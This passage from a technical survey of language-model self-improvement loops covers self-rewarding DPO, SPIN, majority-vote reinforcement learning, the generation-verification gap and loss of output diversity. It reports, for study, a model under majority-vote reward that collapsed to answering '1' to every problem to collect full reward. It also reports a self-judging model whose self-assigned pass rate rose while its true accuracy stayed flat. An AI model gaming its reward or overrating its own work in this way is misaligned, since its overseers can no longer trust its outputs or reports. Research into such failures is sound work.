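Here M is the model in training, β is a constant, and r measures how much further apart training has pushed the two answers' probabilities. The first part sets the size of the update and stays between −β and 0, while the second part sets its direction. ∇log M(w) is the change in the weights that makes w more probable, and ∇log M(l) is the same for l. When the answers are paraphrases of each other, these changes are nearly identical, so their difference is almost zero.

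Wang, Wang and colleagues put this as a bound. If h_w and h_l are the model's internal representations of the two answers, the second part of the gradient is no larger than

C × ‖h_w − h_l‖.

C is finite for every pair but can differ from pair to pair. The proof does not rule out that C grows as the representations converge, so it does not guarantee that the update vanishes.

The researchers also tested the explanation by changing how they chose the rejected answer. In each round, the original model also wrote seven answers, and its worst became the rejected answer if it scored below the current model's worst. This "anchoring" keeps the two answers in each pair clearly different even as the current model improves.

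The table gives length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2 win rates in per cent. The two papers used different GPT-4 versions as the judge, so their absolute win rates are not comparable.

| Run | Model | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, plain loop | Llama 3 8B | 25.47 | 26.93 | 30.38 | 34.87 | 35.49 |
| Wu and colleagues, with judge training | Llama 3 8B | 25.47 | 27.85 | 32.66 | 35.45 | 39.44 |
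| Wang, Wang and colleagues, plain loop | Llama 3.2 3B | 2.99 | 3.93 | 2.74 | 2.57 | 3.37 |
| Wang, Wang and colleagues, plain loop | Llama 3.1 8B | 8.73 | 13.29 | 17.00 | 17.54 | 19.92 |
| Wang, Wang and colleagues, plain loop | Llama 3.1 70B | 19.96 | 29.42 | 33.51 | 33.14 | 35.57 |
| Wang, Wang and colleagues, plain loop | Qwen2.5 7B | 11.45 | 19.82 | 21.66 | 20.24 | 21.53 |
| Wang, Wang and colleagues, plain loop | Mistral 7B | 12.72 | 17.98 | 18.97 | 26.15 | 25.48 |
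| Wang, Wang and colleagues, with anchoring | Llama 3.1 8B | 8.73 | 14.35 | 20.96 | 24.75 | 25.73 |

Anchoring raised the final win rate of Llama 3.1 8B from 19.9% to 25.7%, which is good evidence that the similarity of the pairs had been limiting improvement. But the model still saturated with anchoring. The gains were 5.6, 6.6, 3.8 and 1.0 points, so something else was also limiting improvement, at least on this measure.

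The plain loop leveled off for some models but not others. Qwen2.5 7B made over 80% of its gain in the first round and then stayed flat, and the smallest model hardly improved. Llama 3.1 8B gained 2.4 points in the fourth round, even though its pairs had already become much more alike. The 70-billion-parameter model's score on Arena-Hard rose in every round, from 13.0% to 26.2%, 29.2%, 34.8% and 38.9%. As the training signal weakens, it evidently slows learning well before stopping it.

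After anchoring, the paper's full method trains a temporary model on the anchored pairs and samples answers from it. If the current model scores the best of these answers above its own, that answer becomes the preferred one. Two rounds of this took about as much compute as four plain rounds and brought Llama 3.1 8B to 27.9%.

Two other experiments in the paper show how much the judge and the rejected answers contribute. When a separate 13-billion-parameter grading model replaced the self-judge in the plain loop, the ordinary win rate after four rounds was 28.9%, up from 19.7%, but the length-adjusted rate hardly changed. When the researchers fine-tuned the model only on its own top-rated answers, as STaR does with correct answers, the length-adjusted win rate rose from 8.7% to 9.6% in two rounds and then fell to 6.6%.

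### Learning to tell reference answers from the model's own

SPIN, described in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2024), doesn't use a judge. It uses a dataset of requests with reference answers, which Chen and colleagues treat as human-written. In each round, the current model answers the same requests. The reference answer is always labeled preferred and the model's answer rejected, even if the model's answer is better. Training resembles DPO, and the next round uses fresh answers from the updated model.

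The method has a definite end point. Suppose some function f scores answers, and training looks for the f that best separates reference answers y from the model's answers y′ by making

E[f(x,y)] − E[f(x,y′)]

as large as possible, where x is the request and E means the average. If the model's answers follow the same distribution as the reference answers, the two averages are equal whatever f is. No function can then separate them, and the pairs contain nothing more to learn. Chen, Deng and colleagues prove that their training objective reaches its optimum only at this point. Their model therefore cannot be expected to surpass the people who wrote the references, a limitation that Yuan and colleagues mention when they describe SPIN.

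Before reaching that limit, SPIN can improve a model more than ordinary fine-tuning on the same dataset does. It started with a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model that had already trained on the full dataset. More supervised training on that dataset left the model's scores flat or lowered them. SPIN used 50,000 examples from the dataset and raised the model's average score on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a collection of standard benchmarks, from 58.14 to 63.16.

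Wang, Wang and colleagues had much less success with SPIN on Llama 3.1 8B. The win rate started at 8.7% and was 5.6%, 7.1%, 5.0% and 8.9% after each of the four rounds. A vanishing signal would have left the model unchanged, so it doesn't explain why the first round made it clearly worse. The starting model had already trained on top-ranked answers from much the same sources, so there may have been little left to learn from the references, but the paper does not test this.

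### Rewarding the most common answer

A model can judge its own answers to mathematics problems more simply, by solving each problem many times and counting the most common final answer as correct. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, used this majority vote as the reward in online reinforcement learning. At each step, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote 32 solutions to each of 16 problems. Solutions that agreed with the majority earned a reward of 1 and the rest earned 0, and the researchers updated the model before the next step.

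At first, training on the model's own judgments worked almost as well as training on the true answers. The researchers trained the model separately on three sets of problems and tested it on three sets of competition problems it had not trained on. With each training set, its best average accuracy on the tests was about double that of the original model. When the training data was MATH or old problems from the AIME competition, that accuracy essentially matched the peak reached by training on the true answers.

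On DAPO, a harder set of 17,398 problems, accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while training on the true answers kept slowly improving accuracy. At 16 problems per step, the peak came after 6,400 to 9,600 problems, roughly half of one pass through the dataset. Just as accuracy fell, the reward jumped and the model's outputs diverged sharply from the original model's. Training on MATH for more than two passes led to a similar collapse.

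After 1,200 training steps on DAPO, the model gave the final answer 1 to every problem, surrounded by incoherent text. One problem was to count the positive perfect squares below 2023 that are divisible by 5. The original model started by finding the largest whole number whose square is below 2023. The collapsed model wrote "espionage" and then the answer 1. The correct answer is 8, but 32 identical answers earn the full reward even when they are wrong.

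A simplified example shows where the early gains come from. Suppose the model gives the right answer to one problem 45% of the time and its most common wrong answer 30% of the time. The majority vote is usually right, so training pushes the right answer towards 100%. On a second problem the percentages are reversed, and training pushes the right answer towards zero. Average accuracy rises from 37.5% to 50%, although training has only made the model's most common answers more frequent. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves more generally that rewarding the model's most likely answer drives its probability to 1, whether or not it is correct.

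This result explains why the gains end but not why the model gives the same answer to every problem. If training on each problem affected only that problem, accuracy would settle near that of the original majority vote. But the model uses the same weights for every problem, so training on one changes its answers to others. Shafayat and colleagues argue that giving one answer to everything can be easier to learn than solving hard problems, and it earns the full reward.

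Their other experiments support this account. In one, they took majority votes from the original model once, before training, and used those fixed answers as the reward. Training became much more stable and performance was comparable, so updating the votes had added little benefit and had made collapse possible. In another, they trained on only the easiest third of DAPO, which they could select without an answer key by taking the problems on which the original model's solutions agreed most. Accuracy did not collapse in three passes and reached a level comparable to training on the full dataset with true answers.

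How soon the collapse comes depends on the model and the data. Shafayat and colleagues also tried a larger model, Qwen3-14B-Base, which stayed stable on MATH but collapsed on DAPO. In *Co-rewarding* (2025), majority voting collapsed on MATH as well, and in one example the model reasoned correctly and then gave 0 as its final answer. Across the several models and subjects tested in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), majority voting stayed stable under long training only for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on MATH. According to the related-work survey in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026), it is still unsettled when training without labels works. The survey cites studies in which the apparent gains came from spurious rewards or contaminated data.

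### Fading signals and misleading scores

These loops fail in two different ways. In SPIN and the plain self-rewarding loop, the preferred and rejected answers can become so similar that the model learns little from comparing them. The model then changes less and less, and its score tends to level off. With majority voting on a large set of problems, the training signal remains strong but makes the model's answers more consistent and less correct.

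Shafayat and colleagues also applied majority voting to just the 30 problems of AIME 2024, training and testing on the same problems. The model soon settled on one answer to nearly every problem, and accuracy levelled off without collapsing. Their algorithm samples 32 solutions to each problem and compares each solution's reward with the average reward of the other 31. Once all 32 agree, each earns a reward of 1, so every difference is zero and the weights stop changing. The researchers suggest that a large dataset prevents training from stalling this way, because training on a constant supply of new problems keeps rewarding whatever makes the model more consistent in general.

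The training signal can also fade because the scores are misleading. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, the judge's grades drifted towards 5 out of 5. As grades bunch at the top, ties become more common and the remaining pairs differ less in score, so the model has less to learn from even if its answers still vary in quality.

The score a model gives its own answers can rise while its true accuracy stays the same. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained Qwen3 models on GSM8K with their own verdicts as the reward and with step-by-step reasoning suppressed. The judge's pass rate rose from 72% to 94%, while true accuracy stayed at 20%. Suppressing the reasoning made this an unusually severe test. The pass rate cannot exceed 100%, so a model that is right 95% of the time can overrate itself by at most 5 points.

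Making the judge commit to its own answer before giving a verdict cut the share of wrong answers it accepted from 71.9% to 1.2%, even though it could still see the answer it was judging. Asking it to recompute the answer without committing first left the share at 71.9%. Zhou found that the false approvals did not return during training when this kind of judge supplied the reward.

Without such a judge, the self-assigned score can't be used to decide when to stop training, because it rises both when the model improves and when it collapses. Shafayat and colleagues held back 1% of DAPO, about 174 problems with known answers, and stopped training when accuracy on those problems peaked. The model from that point also scored close to its best on the other test sets.

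## Why does a model's own checking stop adding anything?

When a self-judged loop levels off, its score doesn't show why. The model may no longer tell its good answers from its bad ones, or training may no longer make the good ones more likely. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) separates these possibilities by measuring how much the checking achieves before any training.

### The generation-verification gap

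The generation-verification gap is the accuracy of the answers a verifier accepts minus the accuracy of all the model's answers. If 50% of a model's answers are right, and 65% of the ones it accepts are right, the gap is 15 percentage points.

Formally, f(y|x) is the probability that the model f gives answer y to problem x, and J(f) is its average accuracy. A verifier g scores every answer, and a function w turns the score into a weight, for example 1 above some threshold and 0 below it. The filtered distribution is

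f_g(y|x) ∝ f(y|x) · w(score_g(x,y)),

and the gap is

gap(f,g) = J(f_g) − J(f).

The filtered distribution has the same form as the target q in ReST-EM, with the verifier's score in place of the known reward. When a model checks its own answers, g is f.

A round improves the model only if three conditions hold. The model's answers to a problem must vary in quality, because filtering identical answers changes nothing. The verifier must be informative, which means that it favours right answers over wrong ones. And training must be faithful, so that the new model is about as accurate as the filtered answers were. If training misses that accuracy by at most ε, then

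J(f_{t+1}) − J(f_t) ≥ gap(f_t, f_t) − ε,

where f_t is the model after t rounds. The gap reflects the first two conditions together. A gap of zero can therefore mean that the model can't tell right from wrong, or that its answers have become so alike that there is nothing to choose between.

Song and colleagues drew 128 answers per problem from models that had only been pretrained. In multiple-choice checking, an answer's score is the probability the model gives to the word "Correct" rather than "Incorrect". In binary chain-of-thought checking, the model writes a short justification and then a verdict. The table shows the starting gaps on GSM8K for the four Qwen-1.5 models in their iterated experiment. The multiple-choice column shows the gap from keeping the highest-scoring answers to each problem.

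| Model size | Accuracy (%) | Gap with chain-of-thought checking (points) | Gap with multiple-choice checking (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 53.2 | 4.1 | 7.2 |
| 14 billion | 63.9 | 1.8 | −2.0 |
| 32 billion | 70.3 | 3.1 | −0.2 |
| 72 billion | 74.6 | 3.6 | 4.8 |

How much a model gains from filtering its own answers also depends on the task. On Natural Questions the gain was below 1 percentage point for every model, probably because recognising a correct fact takes the same knowledge as recalling it. On small sudoku puzzles only the largest models benefited, even though checking a grid is much easier than filling one in. Filtering raised the accuracy of the 72-billion-parameter Qwen-2 model from 8.8% to 25.8%, while the 7-billion-parameter version gained nothing.

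In another comparison, Song and colleagues paired each verifier with generators of different sizes. The gap was smaller for stronger generators, whose mistakes are harder to spot. If the same holds within a loop, the gap will shrink as the model's answers improve, even if its judgement stays the same.

### The gap over repeated rounds

In each round of the iterated experiment, the current model wrote answers to GSM8K problems, checked them by chain of thought and trained on the ones it accepted. The gap in accuracy between the accepted answers and all the answers fell almost to zero within two or three rounds. When Song and colleagues tried multiple-choice checking on the 7-billion-parameter model, the gap fell almost to zero after one round. On MATH, the loop saturated in four rounds.

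The gap closed at a similar rate in all four models, so a model ten times larger did not keep improving for longer. But the evidence is fairly coarse. The starting gaps were only 1.8 to 4.1 points, so a difference in rate would be hard to see, and all four models belong to one family.

Chain-of-thought checking raised accuracy a little on most problems, while multiple-choice checking pushed accuracy on each problem strongly up or down. Further filtering changes little when the answers to a problem are nearly all right or nearly all wrong, which would explain why the multiple-choice loop stopped producing gains after one round.

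Part of the first-round gain came from learning the answer format rather than from better mathematics. For the two smaller models, accuracy after round one was higher than the starting accuracy plus the starting gap, which is more than faithful training on the filtered answers should give. Song and colleagues traced the excess to the benchmark's strict scoring, which requires the final answer in a set form that the models learned to use in the first round. Scoring that accepted other forms gave higher accuracy than strict scoring at the start, but the two agreed after round one. The same effect may inflate first-round gains in other papers that start from a pretrained model, making later rounds look weak by comparison.

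The 7-billion-parameter model's pass@k rose over the rounds at small k and fell at large k. Song and colleagues suggest that the model failed to recognise rare correct answers and so converged on wrong answers to some problems. They tested this by changing the verifier. Pass@k at large k no longer fell when they filtered using known answers, but it still fell when they used the 72-billion-parameter model, because that model also approved some wrong answers. This verifier stayed fixed throughout the run, so repeatedly making the same mistakes is enough to cause the fall, even if the verifier doesn't get worse during training.

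The larger models' mistakes were consistent. Song and colleagues collected 64 verdicts on each of several answers per problem, and for the larger models the verdicts on most answers hardly varied. Asking such a model the same question again won't correct it, but asking in a different way might. In one run on the 7-billion-parameter model, the gap was 7.5 points with multiple-choice checking alone, 4.0 with chain-of-thought checking alone, and 9.0 when only answers that passed both were accepted. A model whose gap has closed under one kind of checking may therefore still judge answers usefully under another. Song and colleagues combined checks only in a single round, so it isn't known whether doing so would keep a model improving for more rounds.

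### A constructed example

A small made-up example shows how the gap can close without the verifier getting any worse. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a problem with probability p, and the verifier accepts a fraction a of right answers and a fraction b of wrong ones. Among the accepted answers, the odds of a right one are

(p·a) / ((1−p)·b) = L · p/(1−p), where L = a/b.

Filtering multiplies the odds by L. If training reproduces the accepted answers exactly, each round multiplies them by L again.

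Every problem starts at p = 50%, or odds of 1 to 1. On 80% of the problems, the verifier accepts 60% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, so L is 60/20 = 3. On the other 20%, which contain a tempting mistake, the rates are reversed, so L is 1/3. After one round, accuracy is 75% on the first group and 25% on the second, for a mean of 0.8 × 75 + 0.2 × 25 = 65%.

| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
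|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy where L = 3 (%) | 50 | 75 | 90 | 96.4 | 98.8 |
| Accuracy where L = 1/3 (%) | 50 | 25 | 10 | 3.6 | 1.2 |
| Mean accuracy (%) | 50 | 65 | 74 | 77.9 | 79.3 |
| Pass@8 (%) | 99.6 | 98.0 | 91.4 | 85.0 | 81.9 |

The gains are 15, 9, 3.9 and 1.4 points, and mean accuracy approaches a ceiling of 80%. Pass@8 falls toward 80% as well because the model gradually stops producing correct answers to the second group of problems.

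The gain on a single problem in one round is

p(1−p)(L−1) / (1 + (L−1)p).

The gain from checking is zero if L = 1, because the verifier is then uninformative, and it approaches zero as p nears 0 or 1, because the answers are then almost all wrong or almost all right. In the example, L stays constant across rounds. On a minority of problems, the verifier never helps. On the rest, it still accepts right answers three times as often as wrong ones after four rounds, but there are hardly any wrong answers left to reject.

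The share of problems with L above 1 limits how high accuracy can go, and a larger L means it gets there in fewer rounds. Starting from even odds, reaching 81 to 1 takes two rounds if L is 9, four if L is 3 and about eleven if L is 1.5. The calculation doesn't include the number of parameters, so models of different sizes would saturate at similar rates if their values of L were similar. A perfect verifier never accepts a wrong answer, so accuracy would go to 100% on every problem the model can solve at all, and pass@k would not fall. A stronger but imperfect verifier would have fewer problems with L below 1, but pass@k would still fall on those. Both predictions agree with what Song and colleagues observed.

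The example assumes that L stays fixed, which is unlikely in a real loop. Filtering removes the wrong answers that the verifier rejects most readily and leaves those it tends to accept, so L drifts towards 1. In the extreme case, a verifier that always gives the same verdict on a given answer removes everything it rejects in a single round, and a second round of faithful training changes nothing. The larger Qwen models gave nearly the same verdict each time on most answers, so their first round should have produced much of the gain. Imperfect training spreads the effect over more rounds. Training can also change L by changing the judge, which improved slightly in the self-rewarding run of Yuan and colleagues. The example also assumes that training on one problem doesn't change the answers to others, and the collapse under majority voting shows how badly that assumption can fail.

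### Sharpening towards a fixed target

A model that trains on its own output receives no new information about the task, so it is not obvious why it should improve. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) argue in *Self-Improvement in Language Models* that the model already contains good answers it rarely produces. It can easily compute how probable a given answer is, but finding its most probable answer can be extremely hard. Training on the best of many samples, which they call sharpening, stores the result of this search in the weights, so that the model gives the answer directly.

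In their theory, an answer's score is log p₀(y|x), where p₀ is the original model. The target for each problem is y*, the complete answer with the highest probability under p₀. Greedy decoding can miss y* because choosing the most probable next word at each step doesn't always produce the most probable complete answer.

The simplest algorithm draws N answers to each problem, keeps the most probable and fine-tunes on it. How many samples this takes depends on how often the original model produces the target, measured by the coverage coefficient

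C = E[1/p₀(y*|x)].

If y* has a probability of 1 in 200 on every problem, C is 200. Training a model to give y* with a fixed high probability on all but a fraction ε of problems takes a total number of samples that grows in proportion to C/ε², apart from terms for the size of the model class. Huang and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, no method can do much better if it samples and scores the same number of the original model's answers for every problem. A variant that adapts the number of answers to each problem needs fewer samples, with a total that grows with 1/ε instead of 1/ε². The guarantee for the simplest algorithm assumes that the model being trained can represent the distribution of best-of-N answers.

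In the reinforcement-learning version, training maximises the same score while a penalty of strength β keeps the model close to the original. The optimum is

p(y|x) ∝ p₀(y|x)^(1 + 1/β).

With β = 1, this squares each probability and rescales the results to sum to 1. For example, probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% for three answers become 65.8%, 23.7% and 10.5%. If each further round applied the penalty relative to the latest model and kept the same score, the first answer would rise to 78% and then 87%.

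Sharpening theory doesn't predict how many rounds will be useful. Its results concern the number of samples needed, and with enough samples one round is sufficient. Rounds with fewer samples would take longer to reach the same target, y*. Scoring answers with the latest model instead of the original doesn't change the target, because once y* has more than half the probability, it is also the latest model's most probable answer. Gains should end when the model gives y* nearly every time, and the final accuracy is then the accuracy of y*. The theory doesn't guarantee that y* is correct, but in experiments by Huang and colleagues, correct answers tended to be more probable than incorrect ones for every model and task examined.

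The researchers tested only one round of training, so their results don't show what a second round would do. They drew 50 answers per problem and fine-tuned the model on the most probable one. Relative to the original model's greedy accuracy, Phi3.5-Mini improved by 19% on MATH, 12% on the logic benchmark ProntoQA and 2% on GSM8K, and Mistral-7B improved by 9% on MATH, with an uncertainty of more than 5 points. These figures are favourable because the researchers chose combinations of model and task that had looked promising beforehand and reported the best checkpoint of each run.

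Huang and colleagues' experiments without training give a better idea of where sharpening ends. Choosing the most probable of N answers comes closer to always giving y* as N grows. Most of the improvement came by N = 10 or 20, and in some cases accuracy fell as N increased further, partly because the most probable answers were often short and left out the reasoning. A loop that approaches y* over many rounds could therefore reach its best accuracy before it gets there, then get worse.

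### How fast the gap should close

Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, tried to describe a whole training run with one curve. They build on the gap of Song and colleagues but measure it in uncertainty instead of accuracy, so they don't need known answers. The solver's uncertainty, U_s, is the average of −log p(y|x) over answers the model samples. The verifier's uncertainty, U_v, is the same average over answers the model selects. To select an answer, the model scores 16 of them, drops the low-scoring ones and takes the one with the highest length-adjusted probability. The gap is G = U_s − U_v.

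Sun and colleagues assume that a driving force E, which grows with the gap, pushes both uncertainties down:

dU_s/dt = −αE, dU_v/dt = −βE, E ≈ kG − b.

Here t counts passes through the training problems, and α, β, k and b are constants, with α larger than β because the solver improves faster than the verifier. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives dG/dt = −(α−β)(kG−b), and its solution is

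G(t) = G_∞ + (G₀ − G_∞) e^(−k(α−β)t), with G_∞ = b/k.

A model is more certain of the answers it selects than of its average answer, and this gap shrinks toward a final value. Each pass removes the same fraction of the remaining distance. The final value can be above zero, in which case the model stops improving even though it can still select answers it is more certain of than average.

The number of useful passes follows from the curve. To come within ε of the final gap takes

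t = ln((G₀ − G_∞)/ε) / (k(α−β)).

In one of their fits, to a 1-billion-parameter model, the decay rate was 0.244 per pass. At that rate, half the remaining distance disappears every 2.8 passes and 90% of it within 9.4. The number of rounds worth running depends on the fitted rate and on how small a gain still matters, so two or three is not a special number in this decay model.

The exponential curve fitted well when Sun and colleagues trained four small models for ten passes each. For Phi-4-mini, it explained more than 90% of the variation in uncertainty on both GSM8K and MATH. This isn't a demanding test, since many curves that fall and then flatten would fit a smooth decline about as well. They propose estimating the curve's constants from the first few passes to decide when to stop, but they fitted it to all ten, so their results don't show whether the early passes would have predicted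 the later ones. They call the curve a phenomenological model, meaning that it summarises observed behaviour and isn't derived from how neural networks learn.

Lower uncertainty also doesn't guarantee higher accuracy. In most runs accuracy rose as uncertainty fell, but on MATH the accuracy of Phi-3.5-mini and Phi-3-mini fell after several passes while their uncertainty kept falling. Sun and colleagues suspect that the models had trained on wrong answers they were confident in. On GSM8K, Llama-3.2-3B's selected answers became less accurate than its ordinary ones after eight passes, so the gap, as Song and colleagues define it, had turned negative.

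The theory also implies that a better verifier raises the final level. Sun and colleagues tested this by replacing some of the model's selected answers with answers from DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model. The table shows how much the accuracy of the selected answers initially changes when DeepSeek-V3 supplies them all, and how much the model's final accuracy on the training problems changes.

| Model and dataset | Change in selected answers (points) | Change in final accuracy (points) |
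|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini, MATH | +5.9 | +1.2 |
| Phi-4-mini, GSM8K | +1.0 | +0.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MATH | +1.0 | +3.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, GSM8K | −1.6 | −0.8 |

In all four cases, the quality of the final model changed in the same direction as the quality of the selected answers, but not in proportion. The largest improvement in the selected answers brought only a third of the gain that Llama-3.2-3B got from a much smaller improvement.

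### Why loops with known answers also level off

The closing gap can't fully explain saturation, because loops that check against known answers also level off. These loops accept only right answers, so the gap stays open as long as the model gets some problems right on one try and wrong on another. Pang and colleagues' MATH run was flattening at about 21% accuracy, with many wrong answers still to reject. The limit in such a run must come from what training achieves or from problems the model never solves.

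Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Task-Centric Theory for Iterative Self-Improvement with Easy-to-Hard Curricula*, offer a theory for this case, in which the verifier is reliable but the number of problems is limited. A better model gets more answers accepted, which gives the next round more training data. Leaving out a small correction for sampling error, they prove that if accuracy is x before a round, then with high probability it is at least

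F(x) = 1 − γ − A/√x

after it. Here γ is a small share of problems on which the model may do much worse than its average, and A shrinks as the number of problems per round grows. The proof assumes a finite set of candidate models that includes one matching the filtered answers, and that training stays close to the starting model.

With made-up values of γ = 0.05 and A = 0.2, a model that starts at 40% accuracy has a guaranteed accuracy of 63% after one round, then 70%, 71% and 71%. The gains from extra data are large at first and then shrink, because the guarantee depends on the square root of accuracy and few additional answers remain to be accepted. With more problems per round, the guarantee would level off at a higher accuracy. If the starting accuracy is too low, the guarantee doesn't rise at all.

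The shape resembles that of the published runs, but F is a lower bound, so a model could reach 90% even if F stops rising at 71%. Liu and colleagues therefore show when improvement is guaranteed, but not the round at which it must end.

### Removing noise and then losing the signal

The theories so far mostly lead to a plateau. Wu, Yang and Sun (2026), in *Why Self-Training Helps and Hurts*, derive a reversal, though in a setting far simpler than a language model. They study linear regression, which predicts a number as a weighted sum of input features, in the case where there are more features than training examples. The first model learns from noisy labels. In each later round, a new model learns from fresh inputs labelled by the previous model, and no verifier checks the labels.

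When there are fewer examples than features, each round's data covers only some of the directions in which the weights can point, and the new model loses what its predecessor learned in the others. Much of what it loses at first is noise from the original labels, so predictions improve. But it also loses some signal, and that loss builds up over the rounds.

Their simplest case has one direction in which the inputs vary s times as much as in any other, and the true weights lie along it. Write τ for the number of features per example minus one, r² for the strength of the signal and σ² for the noise in the original labels. After t rounds, the error is B_t + V_t. The part due to forgotten signal is

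B_t = r²s · (1 − (s/(s+τ))^(t+1))²,

which grows with every round. The part due to noise and random sampling is

V_t = V_{t−1}/(1+τ) + τr² · s^(2t+1)/(s+τ)^(2t+2),

which starts at V₀ = σ²/τ + τsr²/(s+τ)² and dies away.

For instance, with s = 25, τ = 1, r² = 1 and σ² = 2, the total error starts at 2.07 and goes to 1.19, 0.87, 0.84, 0.97 and 1.21 over five rounds, so it is lowest after the third. With much cleaner labels (σ² = 0.1), the first round raises the error from 0.17 to 0.24, and the best number of rounds is zero. With s = 100 and σ² = 2, the error is lowest after round four. The theory therefore predicts a specific stopping point that depends on the noise and on how strongly the signal stands out. Wu, Yang and Sun also derive a way to estimate this stopping point from the data.

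Their experiments on synthetic regression data confirm the predicted curves. The result applies to language models only by analogy, because a language model's loop usually filters its answers and samples them at random, while the regression loop does neither. The rise and fall looks like the 15-round runs of Wang and colleagues, but overfitting or a judge with consistent errors could produce the same shape, so the resemblance alone is weak evidence that those models were losing signal.

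## Does shrinking output diversity cause the plateau?

Self-training levels off even when every round checks the model's answers against known ones, which is a reliable test throughout. One possible cause is a loss of diversity. Over the rounds, a model's answers to a given problem become more alike, and choosing among 32 nearly identical answers achieves little. Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *B-STaR*, suspect that this is the main bottleneck in self-training.

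The argument is that training on the selected answers makes the alternatives rarer, so the next round's samples resemble each other more. The verifier then has less to choose between, and the answers it selects differ little from what the model would have written anyway, so the model learns little from them.

Experiments support the first two steps well. The last two are harder to establish, because answers also become more alike when a model gets better. A model that improves from 50% to 95% accuracy on a problem must give less varied final answers.

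### Wording, solution path and final answer

Solutions to the baker's problem (6 trays of 12 rolls, 45 sold) can differ only in wording, or they can use different methods. One method is to multiply 6 by 12 and subtract 45. Another is to convert the 45 rolls to 3 trays and 9 rolls, which leaves 2 trays and 3 rolls. Both give 27. A solution with a mistake might give 17 instead.

Variety in final answers matters most within a round, because a verifier with an answer key checks only the final answer. If the correct answer is 27 and all 32 samples end there, the verifier accepts them all. Variety in solution paths doesn't change the score on that problem, but it may help on others, since a method that is roundabout for one problem could be natural for a harder one. Variety in wording probably matters least, because paraphrased solutions use the same method.

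Keeping only correct answers doesn't by itself change the ratio between the paths that lead to them. Suppose a model solves a problem correctly by multiplying 30% of the time and by counting trays 10% of the time, and is wrong otherwise. Among the correct solutions, 75% use multiplication and 25% use tray counting, the same three-to-one ratio as before. But a real round keeps only a few solutions. If it keeps four, there is a 32% chance (0.75⁴) that none of them uses tray counting. Training then makes that path rarer, so the next round is even more likely to miss it. A loop can therefore lose paths by chance even if its verifier is perfect.

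Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, prove a similar result for reinforcement learning in a much simpler setting. The learner chooses repeatedly among several equally good actions and one bad one. In the simplest algorithm they study, the average change in a good action's score at each step is

η · p_i · p_bad,

where η is the step size, p_i is the probability of that action and p_bad is the probability of the bad one. Good actions that are already likely therefore gain fastest. Once the bad action has nearly disappeared, the average change is close to zero, but random changes continue. With a small enough step size, the learner is certain to end up choosing a single good action every time. A penalty for moving away from the original model prevents this and keeps the good actions in their original proportions, but it can't make them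 more varied than they were at the start.

Dang and colleagues also measured the loss of variety in a real model. They fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B, a 2-billion-parameter model, for ten passes over rephrased school mathematics problems and drew 100 solutions to each GSM8K test problem. The solutions became less varied in their final answers, sequences of arithmetic operations and meaning. The training solutions came from an existing dataset, so a model can lose variety without training on its own output.

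When final answers lose variety, pass@k suffers. If p is the chance of solving a given problem in one try, then for k of 2 or more,

average pass@k ≤ 1 − ( (1 − mean p)² + variance of p )^(k/2).

For k = 2 the two sides are equal. A model with a 50% chance on every problem has a pass@2 of 75%. A model that always solves half the problems and never solves the others has the same accuracy, but its solve rate has a variance of 0.25 across problems and its pass@2 is only 50%. Gemma moved towards this second pattern as training continued.

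The model could still produce some of the missing right answers. With ordinary sampling, Gemma's best pass@2 was about 57%. Dang and colleagues estimate that trying its two most common distinct answers to each problem would have raised this to 76%. The second try in ordinary sampling often repeated the first answer, and self-training loops collect their data with the same kind of sampling.

### Accuracy rose while variety fell

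Wu, Li and Liu (2024), in *Progress or Regress?*, looked for this loss in self-training. They tested Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on CommonsenseQA, GSM8K, MATH and MBPP, a set of short programming problems. The first iteration was ordinary supervised training. In each later iteration, the latest model wrote 50 answers per problem, which the researchers checked against known answers before training the model further.

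The experiments compared three ways of training: fine-tuning the model on its right answers, using DPO on pairs of right and wrong answers, and alternating between the two. Accuracy generally rose, then flattened or dipped slightly after four or five iterations, or three or four rounds of training on the model's own answers. The table gives Mistral's percentage accuracy after supervised training and at its best later iteration.

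| Task | After supervised training | Fine-tuning | DPO | Alternating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 73.4 | 77.8 | 79.9 | 79.6 |
| GSM8K | 61.8 | 68.9 | 71.0 | 72.8 |
| MATH | 11.6 | 15.4 | 15.3 | 17.6 |
| MBPP | 35.2 | 35.8 | 37.0 | 36.4 |

Wu, Li and Liu then measured how varied Mistral's answers were. They counted distinct word sequences, compared the meanings of whole solutions, and for mathematics counted distinct equations. All three measures fell over the iterations under every training method, among right answers as well as wrong ones, so the model wasn't just making fewer kinds of mistakes. DPO preserved slightly more variety of meaning than fine-tuning did.

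The researchers also tested whether later models could solve new problems. For each later model, they collected the test problems that it solved with greedy decoding and the first-iteration model did not. When they sampled up to 64 answers to each of these problems from the first-iteration model, it solved nearly all of them at least once. Most of the improvement therefore came from giving right answers more reliably, as sharpening theory predicts. This test is weaker on CommonsenseQA, where a model can also pick the right option by chance.

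After training on GSM8K, the models were tested on unfamiliar problems from the algebra part of MATH, which has five difficulty levels. Fine-tuning and the alternating method lowered overall accuracy, while DPO raised it. Under all three methods, the accuracy gap between the easiest and hardest levels grew as a share of accuracy on the easiest. The researchers conclude that the models had come to favour easy problems at the expense of hard ones. But if accuracy rises from 50% to 60% on the easiest level and stays at 15% on the hardest, this relative gap grows from 70% to 75% even though accuracy fell on neither level.

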